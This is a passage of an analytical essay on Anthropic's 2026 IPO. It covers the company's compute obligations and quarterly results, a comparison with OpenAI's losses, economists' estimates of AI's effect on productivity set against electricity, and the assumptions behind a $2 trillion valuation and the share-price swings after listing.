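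Gruber's other question has held up much better. He asked how a company with large losses on $13 billion of costs would ever break even when it spent more than $100 billion a year. His spending figure almost exactly matched the payment schedule that emerged later, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it can cover that amount from revenue.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argues that the public S-1 shows Anthropic at its best, just before more than $430 billion of obligations it cannot cancel begin to weigh on the business. He quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky, who expects the company to become much more capital-intensive. The results published five days later fit this view, since compute efficiency fell and the operating profit disappeared.

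Zitron also accuses Anthropic of intentionally misleading investors, but the evidence is weak. The obligations he cites come from Anthropic's own filing, and the company published its worse third-quarter results more than two weeks before it sold any shares. An investor who read only the first-half figures could still have been too optimistic.

Azhar thinks Anthropic has turned from a lab into a business that "looks like it can become reliably profitable". He adds that the S-1 does not show whether the company can keep growing fast enough to pay for its compute. This is a narrow claim, and it fits the evidence well. Mowshowitz goes further and calls Anthropic profitable. He wrote before the third-quarter loss, but his main evidence was cash flow, which stayed positive.

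Azhar and Zitron disagree less about 2026 than their tone suggests. Both treat the compute bill as the open question, but Azhar gives more weight to how fast Anthropic has improved, and Zitron to the fact that the bill is certain and the revenue isn't. Two good quarters out of the next four would not prove either right, because the largest yearly payments don't start until late 2027.

### OpenAI's results

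OpenAI is the closest comparison, though as a private company it has published much less. Its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, as customers adopted its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

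The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
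| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Stock-based pay | about $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Result after stock-based pay | about $1.4 billion profit | $13.5 billion loss |

The last row excludes Anthropic's donation charge. The two companies may define their adjusted results somewhat differently, and OpenAI reports some cloud sales net, but these accounting differences are far too small to explain a gap of almost $15 billion.

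A likely reason is that the companies have different customers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom use compute without paying. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in February and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. A year of that revenue would cover about eight days of OpenAI's third-quarter adjusted loss. OpenAI is also moving towards Anthropic's market. Its president, Greg Brockman, says its business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue.

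Some of OpenAI's own numbers are a reason for caution. Landymore writes that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

OpenAI can keep making losses for some time. According to *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026), it had more than $73 billion at the end of March and has since received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. Even if all $21 billion of its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters had used cash, it would still have well over $100 billion. Zitron nevertheless sees signs of desperation in OpenAI's latest funding round, which raised $11 billion of the $30 billion the company had hoped for.

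If OpenAI can afford to keep losing $11 billion a quarter, it can sell below cost for years to win business customers, and Anthropic would have to match its prices or lose those customers. If investors become less willing to fund OpenAI, it will have to raise prices or spend less on computing, and either would help Anthropic.

OpenAI's margin improved from −150% to −109% in the quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. That is about $1.24 of extra cost per extra dollar of revenue, compared with 94 cents for Anthropic. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much larger in total profit than in profit from their latest growth.

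## The claim that AI will change the economy more than electricity did

Anthropic can pay for its compute from revenue only if customers spend several times as much on Claude as they do now. It gave investors a reason to expect this in the draft prospectus, where it claimed that AI will transform the world economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. That is Wang's paraphrase, but Reuters directly quoted a related passage in which Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

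The claim is about AI in general, but some readers took it to be about Anthropic. Gruber wrote that the company's real message was that "Anthropic alone will" transform the economy, and that the share sale made no sense otherwise. Reuters reported no such message. Still, his reading points to a gap in the argument, because AI could transform the economy while Anthropic earned little from it.

### The $40 trillion market

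Anthropic estimated in its public S-1 that all knowledge work worldwide was worth over $40 trillion in 2025, and described its opportunity as expanding that amount, according to Parekh. The $40 trillion is about a third of the world's yearly output.

Companies going public often publish such a figure, called a total addressable market. It is the revenue a company would have if it captured every sale in its market, so it is not a forecast. In August the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Anthropic would put its market at more than $30 trillion. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compared that with the $2.4 trillion in revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Anthropic's estimate was so high because it counted the value of human labour instead of spending on software.

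The value of labour is a poor guide to what AI developers can charge. Suppose a company pays an accountant $100 for a report, and an AI model can write it for $3 of computing. If several developers offer such models, competition might bring the price down to $5. The company then saves $95 and the developer receives $5. Developers would take in $100 only if customers ordered twenty times as many reports at that price.

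Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that companies tend to build more software when it gets cheaper, but that processing insurance claims faster may just reduce the work required. Programmers were Anthropic's first big group of customers, so it may grow less in other professions than its growth so far suggests.

However, Anthropic would need average revenue of $219 billion a year to keep its scheduled compute payments at 48% of revenue, which is only about 0.5% of $40 trillion. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market when it listed in 2019, and its 2024 revenue of about $44 billion was 0.7% of that. The market is therefore large enough, but how much of it developers can turn into revenue is a harder question.

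### Four premises

The claim about the economy depends on the first three of these premises. Anthropic's shareholders also need the fourth.

1. AI can do most cognitive work.
2. Companies adopt it quickly.
3. Output rises accordingly.
4. AI developers keep a worthwhile share of the gain.

The strongest evidence concerns AI's abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), four economists at the US Federal Reserve note that models can complete longer and longer software tasks and that better methods make them about three times more efficient each year. They also cite AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

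Programming and mathematics suit AI unusually well because a computer can often check the result. A lawyer's advice or a manager's decision may take years to prove right or wrong, and someone has to be accountable for it. AI can therefore be very good at most of the tasks in a job before an employer is willing to give it the whole job.

### How long electricity took

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Carollo and colleagues say such technologies spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. AI appears to do all three, and the economists think it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

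Those effects can take decades to arrive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until around 1919. Factory productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

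David's explanation is about factory layout. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shaft and belts, and saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then have a single storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped the whole factory. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still made money.

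AI should spread faster than electricity did, because businesses can use it over the internet without putting up new buildings, but they may still need to reorganise. An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and departments is a bit like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shaft.

Many large companies have adopted AI, but their use of it so far is limited. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' expenses in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Carollo and colleagues found that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

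Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, sorts companies into three groups in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Yicai, 2026). Most have not really started using AI. Some are less productive for now because they pay people to explore the technology but don't yet get more done. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Economists call this dip before a rise a "J-curve". If Furman is right, a few companies have made large gains that are currently hard to see in average productivity figures.

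The history of the internet shows the risk of concluding too early that a technology has failed. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Smith (2026) notes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the United States was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology when Krugman wrote this. But that boom had faded by the mid-2000s.

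### Why estimates of AI's effect differ so much

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. By productivity he meant total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment. His method multiplies three numbers:

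productivity gain = share of work AI could affect × part of it worth handing to AI within ten years × average cost saving

The first column of the table gives his numbers, rounded. The other two use invented ones.

| | Acemoglu | Wider use, larger savings | Much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Part worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | 75% |
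| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 40% | 50% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4% | 15% |
| Gain per year | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so raising each by a factor of two to four makes the result more than twenty times as large. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as writing and customer support. Today's AI agents can finish whole programming jobs, so his inputs now look too low, at least for software. His method also covers only savings on existing work and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

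The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence for each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his result. They also calculated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital technology boom around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched the electricity boom of the 1920s. The electricity figure is a useful benchmark for Anthropic's claim.

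Larger forecasts depend on whether AI can do nearly everything or only most things. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion and the economists Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth even when everything else becomes very cheap. In the simplest case, the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and people whose work AI takes over move into what remains. The limit is then:

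largest possible output = current output ÷ share of work AI cannot do

If knowledge work is a third of the economy and AI did all of it for free, output could rise by at most 50%. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 2 percentage points to growth each year, more than electricity's 1.3. If AI could do 90% of all work, including physical work through robots, output could rise tenfold, and if it could do all work, this limit would disappear.

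Some economists think that if AI could do all the work, growth could become explosive, which usually means 30% a year or more. Normally an economy can build more machines but soon runs short of people to operate them. With AI doing the work, machines could build more machines without that limit. Suppose an AI system costs $100 to build and earns $50 a year after running costs. If its owners spend $30 of that on new systems, the number of systems grows by 30% a year. Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI would add to this growth, because each new system would also be better than the last.

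In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the objections to predictions of explosive growth, such as regulation and tasks that only people can do. They found none decisive, but they also thought high confidence in such growth was unjustified. One weak point in the example above is that the systems keep earning $50 each only if demand, power supplies and chip factories all grow as fast as the number of systems.

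### Anthropic's own scenarios

Anthropic's researchers published three scenarios for the US economy in September 2026. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results for January 2030, starting from an economy of about $31 trillion in January 2026. The growth rates in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Average growth per year | Compared with no AI |
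|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | 2.0% | |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 4.1% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 9.4% | 32% higher |

Press coverage has sometimes treated the extreme scenario as Anthropic's forecast. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), for example, reported that the company's models forecast a near doubling of the economy. The increase is 43%, the highest of three scenarios. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the number "very outlandish", though he argued that it follows if the technology keeps improving.

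Few forecasters expect AI to change the economy that much. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, about 80% of people in each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

The next table lists the estimates. They are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods, and some measure productivity while others measure GDP.

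| Estimate | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | 0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.7 |
| AI matches digital technology | 0.8 |
| Furman | about 1 |
| AI matches electricity | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | about 2 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | about 7.4 |

Furman told Yicai that he expects US labour productivity (output per hour of work) to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. That would make AI one of the most important technologies of the past century, but slightly less important than electricity.

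Anthropic's modest scenario also falls well short of the claim in its prospectus. Both could still be true, since the scenarios end in 2030 and AI's largest effects could come later, as electricity's did. But Anthropic's research leaves open whether the claim will be true by the time most of its compute payments are due.

### What AI has added to the economy so far

AI has mostly affected the US economy through the money companies spend on building it. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in investment between 2025 and 2032, which is more relative to GDP than the railway, highway or telecom booms. AI may therefore attract more investment than earlier technologies did, even if it doesn't bring greater benefits.

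*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that even this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the boom with a scenario in which data centre spending stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, mainly computers, which add nothing to US output. Higher share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brought the estimated total effect to about 0.6%.

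Furman's estimate leaves out any benefit from using AI, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that AI has done little for the economy. A similar calculation for the railways would count the iron and the labourers' wages, but not the freight that the trains later carried.

The benefits of using AI should appear in productivity, but Furman finds the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". In July he suggested that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, while labour productivity grew by 2.1% a year. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that began before generative AI spread. They also find only small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few occupations.

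Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Yicai that total factor productivity did not explain the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and had fallen in 2026. More equipment alone can raise output per hour, and the data centre boom has added a great deal of it.

These results fit Acemoglu's small estimate, but they also fit the early years of electricity. In 1899, electric motors still had almost no effect on factory output.

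There is better evidence for Anthropic's statement that compute limits demand. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other goods for data centres had become more expensive as demand grew faster than production, and Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity all summer. But demand has other limits. Anthropic's compute costs grew much faster than its revenue in the third quarter, while competitors' models were improving. Customers who want more Claude at today's prices may want much less if Anthropic has to charge more.

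### Who keeps the gains

Economists who expect AI to be transformative can still doubt that its developers will earn much from it. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), by two economists, calls investors' hopes for AI revenue unrealistic but adds that this should not detract from AI's possible effects on the economy.

The companies that built earlier general-purpose technologies often kept little of the gain. Many American railways borrowed heavily to lay competing lines, and companies owning about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt in the depression of the 1890s. Farmers and manufacturers still benefited from cheap transport. State regulators limited what electricity companies could charge, while General Electric prospered by selling equipment. Around 2000, several companies that had laid internet cables went bankrupt. Google and Amazon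 later made fortunes from services that used such cables, and Smith cites research that found large gains for consumers too.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. Competitors copied the innovations, and the rest of the value went to customers as lower prices.

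The table applies his share, and a more generous 10%, to the amounts that AI adds to US GDP in Anthropic's scenarios. It leaves out other countries, as well as benefits that GDP does not measure, so it is only a rough guide.

| Scenario | Added to US GDP in 2030 | Innovators keep 2.2% | Innovators keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.54 trillion | $12 billion | $54 billion |
| Substantial | $2.78 trillion | $61 billion | $278 billion |
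| Extreme | $10.88 trillion | $239 billion | $1,088 billion |

All AI developers and chipmakers would share these profits. Innovators would earn slightly more with a 10% share in the substantial scenario than with a 2.2% share in the extreme scenario. So the share that developers keep can matter as much to shareholders as AI's effect on the economy.

Some innovators have kept far more than 2.2%. Microsoft earned very high profits from personal computers for decades, because software written for Windows did not run on other systems and customers were reluctant to leave. Parekh thinks Anthropic is following Microsoft by letting others build on Claude and then offering its own products in the best categories, as Microsoft did with Excel. But sending a request to another AI model is much easier than replacing Windows was.

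Anthropic's accounts show how much of customers' money it keeps at present. Parekh gives its costs for each $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | about $14.60 |
| Research and development, including training | about $60 |
| Sales and marketing, including cloud companies' fees and compute for free users | $23 |
| Administration | $6 |

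Anthropic charged paying customers almost seven times what it cost to serve them, which is where some reports get an 85% gross margin. Parekh warns that this figure is flattering, and that some analysts put the margin in the low 60s when they count more costs. Even so, competition had not yet pushed prices down to the cost of running the models.

Anthropic spent most of the difference on research and training new models. Much of that money went to its computing suppliers, so competition between developers can benefit chipmakers and cloud companies even while prices stay high.

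Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that faster automation would also shift income from labour to capital in Anthropic's scenarios. "Capital" includes the owners of every business that uses AI, so AI developers could receive very little of that income.

### What evidence would settle the question

Economists still disagree about how much the railways contributed to the American economy. In 1964 Robert Fogel calculated that the United States would have lost less than 5% of its 1890 output without them. *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, puts the loss at about a quarter because it also counts the gains from better transport letting factories expand in places where they had been too small. Measuring AI's effect precisely could take just as long, but a few measures should show within several years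 whether it is ordinary or exceptional.

| Measure | Latest evidence | Ordinary effect | Larger effect than electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour productivity growth | 2.1% a year since 2019 | up to 3%, fading within about ten years | well above 3% for ten years or more |
| Where productivity rises | mainly large technology companies | technology and a few other industries | most industries, including law, insurance and health care |
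| Prices of work AI can do | software prices have risen | small or temporary falls | large, lasting falls in many services |

The claim sets a high threshold for productivity growth because the information technology boom brought growth of about 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. A few years at that rate would only put AI on par with the internet. Economists would also need to see total factor productivity rise, to distinguish the effect of better methods from that of more spending on equipment.

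AI's effect on the economy may show up first in prices. If AI can do an accountant's work for a twentieth of the cost and accountants compete, customers should soon pay less. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have risen instead, possibly because the products now include AI features.

Weak national productivity figures in 2027 would not refute Anthropic's claim, because its supporters could point to the J-curve. A fairer test would compare companies that started using AI heavily in 2025 or 2026 with similar companies that did not. If the early users are no more productive after five years, slow adoption would not explain the weak figures. If they are far ahead and their competitors are copying them, the gains should spread much as they did after factory owners saw what a motor on every machine could do.

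## What a $2 trillion valuation assumes

Investors had to value Anthropic long before anyone could know how far AI will change the economy. In August 2026, several of the company's backers told the *Financial Times* they expected it to list at $2 trillion or more, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). That was more than twice its value in the May funding round. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, but by early December its shares were worth more than $2 trillion.

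A $2 trillion valuation makes sense only if Anthropic earns roughly $100 billion a year by about 2030, or if investors still expect very fast growth then.

### Share price and share count

A company's market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. There are two common ways to count the shares. The "outstanding" count includes only shares that already exist, while the "fully diluted" count also includes shares the company has promised, such as those for employees and holders of convertible notes.

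Anthropic's market value depends heavily on which shares are counted. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave a value of $1.57 trillion at a price of $118.86, which implies 13.2 billion shares, presumably those outstanding. At the same price, all of the roughly 18 billion shares that Anthropic has issued or promised were worth $2.14 trillion. Headlines in November gave values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion for the same price range of $70 to $78, and Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) traced the gap to the share count.

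The fully diluted count is better here because it includes the shares Amazon can claim through its notes. It is probably slightly too high, because some employees will leave before they receive their shares. At 18 billion shares, a $2 trillion valuation is about $111 a share.

### Why a loss-making company can be worth so much

Shareholders own a claim on future profits, so a loss matters mainly as evidence about later years. Suppose a company loses $10 this year and will then earn $20 every year. A buyer who wants a 10% return could pay $190 for it, because $20 a year is a 10% return on $200 and the buyer also has to cover the $10 loss.

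Anthropic's future profits are much harder to predict, so investors often compare its value with its revenue instead. The resulting multiple depends heavily on which revenue they use:

| Revenue | Amount | $2 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 436 |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 57 |
| Run rate in May 2026 | $47 billion | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 29 |
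| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 25 |

A $2 trillion valuation is almost 18 times as high relative to 2025 revenue as it is relative to the October run rate. The 2025 multiple isn't very useful because Anthropic now takes in far more each quarter than it did in all of 2025. Third-quarter revenue times four is a better base than the October run rate, which a short burst of usage can distort.

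AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) points out that such multiples are too high when a company holds cash, because part of the price pays for the cash rather than the business. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from the listing and the private sale to suppliers. Added to the cash it held at the end of September, that makes about $249 billion. Subtracting this from a $2 trillion valuation leaves $1.75 trillion for the business, or 26 times annualised third-quarter revenue.

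### The profit that $2 trillion requires

In August, the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, traded at about 34 times its past year's profit and 25 times its expected profit for the next year. Gerut calculated that Anthropic would need yearly profits of roughly $59 billion to $79 billion to be worth $2 trillion at those multiples. Amazon earned $77.7 billion in its most recent financial year.

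Anthropic would need to earn that profit today to be priced like an average company in the index. It does not earn that much yet, and its shareholders want a return for waiting, so the later profit has to be larger.

Suppose an investor buys all of Anthropic for $2 trillion at the end of 2026 and wants to earn 10% a year. Suppose also that the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, and that the market values it at 25 times its yearly profit at the end of 2030.

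value needed at the end of 2030 = $2 trillion × 1.10⁴ = $2.93 trillion

profit needed = $2.93 trillion ÷ 25 = $117 billion

The table repeats the calculation for other returns. It also gives the revenue Anthropic would need if it kept 20% or 33% of its revenue as profit. Google's parent, Alphabet, keeps about 33%.

| Return the investor wants | Value needed | Profit needed | Revenue at a 20% margin | Revenue at a 33% margin |
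|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | $2.72 trillion | $109 billion | $544 billion | $330 billion |
| 10% a year | $2.93 trillion | $117 billion | $586 billion | $355 billion |
| 12% a year | $3.15 trillion | $126 billion | $629 billion | $381 billion |

Anthropic will issue new shares to its employees. If that raised the share count by 2% a year, the profit needed for a 10% return would rise to about $127 billion.

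### PitchBook's scenarios for $965 billion

In June, Rolfes made a similar calculation at PitchBook for the $965 billion valuation from the May funding round. He used free cash flow instead of profit and assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Anthropic would then need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. He expected the company to turn 30% to 35% of revenue into free cash flow at gross margins of 40% to 50%, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

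| Scenario | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| What $965 billion requires | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

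Even the bull scenario falls well short of $2 trillion. Scaling the $965 billion row up to $2 trillion gives about $250 billion to $280 billion of free cash flow and $715 billion to $930 billion of revenue.

It may seem odd that Rolfes needs about as much cash for $965 billion as the earlier example needs profit for $2 trillion. The main reason is what each assumes about the years after 2030. If cash flow grows by 3% a year forever, an investor who wants 12% will pay only about 11 times the yearly amount:

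multiple = 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = 11

By the same formula, a multiple of 25 would require cash flow to grow by 8% a year. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's value therefore concerns the 2030s, for which there is hardly any evidence.

Anthropic has done better since June than Rolfes expected. He predicted revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026, and the company had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September. He called the third quarter the real test of its margin because in July Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full price for computing. By his method, which subtracts only compute costs from revenue, the margin rose from 28% in the first quarter to 52% in the second, then fell to 42% in the third. That is within the range he thought a $965 billion valuation required, but closer to the bottom.

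### Goldman Sachs' forecast

Goldman Sachs, one of the two lead banks for the share sale, was far more optimistic than PitchBook. Its analysts expected revenue of about $685 billion in 2030, Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, reported during the road show. 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026) gives more of the forecast:

| Year | Revenue | Operating result | Free cash flow |
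|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $52 billion | | |
| 2027 | $136 billion | $40.4 billion loss | −$65.7 billion |
| 2029 | $442 billion | a profit | negative |
| 2030 | $685 billion | $65.2 billion profit | $33.6 billion |

Goldman's clients were trying to sell shares, which is a reason to treat its forecast with caution. According to *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍, 2026), Goldman gave the forecast to potential investors orally, and Anthropic itself reportedly expected $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Goldman's figures for 2027 and 2029 imply about $245 billion for 2028, if revenue grows at a steady rate between them.

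The forecast is conservative for the near term, though. Revenue of $52 billion in 2026 implies $18.8 billion in the fourth quarter, only 11% more than in the third. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $20 billion a quarter.

Even Goldman's figures do not easily support $2 trillion. After tax at the US federal rate of 21%, an operating profit of $65.2 billion leaves about $52 billion. For the investor in the example to earn 10% a year, the market would have to value Anthropic at 57 times that after-tax profit at the end of 2030. Investors sometimes pay such multiples, but only when they expect profits to keep rising quickly.

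Goldman forecasts a small profit for Anthropic relative to revenue because it expects the company to spend almost $400 billion a year on compute by the end of the decade. That would be about 58% of 2030 revenue, the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. Each five-percentage-point reduction in that share would add $34 billion to operating profit. A buyer at $2 trillion who accepts Goldman's revenue forecast may still need Anthropic to become much more efficient.

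Cape Fear Advisors calculated how much an investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years, assuming that revenue eventually grows at the fastest pace Alphabet kept up for a decade. If Anthropic's revenue were about $82 billion in the next year, the investor would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If it were $193 billion, the investor would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. The low case looks too pessimistic, since the October run rate was $81 billion and growing. Goldman's estimate of $136 billion for 2027 is about midway between the two revenue figures.

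### The offer and trading since the listing

In early September, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would end its first day of trading worth $2 trillion or more at about 60%, according to AllMind. By the time Anthropic set its price, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% since early October, but investors had ordered almost seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald called the price "too rich for our tastes" in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

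The 980 million shares at $83 each came to about $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and its co-founders received the rest for shares they sold. The private sale to suppliers brought the whole transaction to $119.5 billion.

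*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the opening price, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's close. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the following week's low and the price on 30 November. The latest prices are from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), and the 3 December close follows from the percentage fall it reports.

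| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer | Value at 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 34% higher | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | 17% higher | $1.75 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | 7% higher | $1.60 trillion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | 11% lower | $1.33 trillion |
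| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | 46% higher | $2.18 trillion |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | 50% higher | $2.24 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | 38% higher | $2.06 trillion |

The backers' target of $2 trillion was too high for the listing but close to the market price two weeks later. If Anthropic had sold its shares at $111, it would have raised about $40 billion more from the public and its suppliers. But the fall to $73.85 suggests $83 was a defensible price at the time.

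### Comparison with SpaceX and OpenAI

Press reports ranked Anthropic's listing second by value, behind SpaceX's in June. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), for example, compared $1.5 trillion with $1.77 trillion. The ranking is right, but the comparison understates the gap because the two figures use different share counts. AllMind shows that SpaceX's $1.77 trillion was $135 multiplied by 13.08 billion outstanding shares. Anthropic's 13.2 billion outstanding shares were worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price and about $1.6 trillion at the close on 3 December.

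SpaceX was much more expensive relative to its sales. Its offer price valued it at 94.5 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Anthropic's offer price valued it at 31 times its revenue for the twelve months to September, based on outstanding shares. SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, so its multiple is a weak guide to what an AI developer is worth.

OpenAI is more similar but has no public share price. It most recently sought a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's multiple was 22 at the offer price and 32 on 3 December, close to the multiple OpenAI was seeking, even though OpenAI's losses were far larger.

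### What the share price says about the finances

The share price rose 68% between its low in late November and its high on 4 December, although Anthropic published no new accounts in that time. On 4 December, the company lost about $175 billion in value, five times its revenue for the past year, within 17 minutes of the market's opening. Such swings mostly reflect changes in what investors expect or how much risk they will accept.

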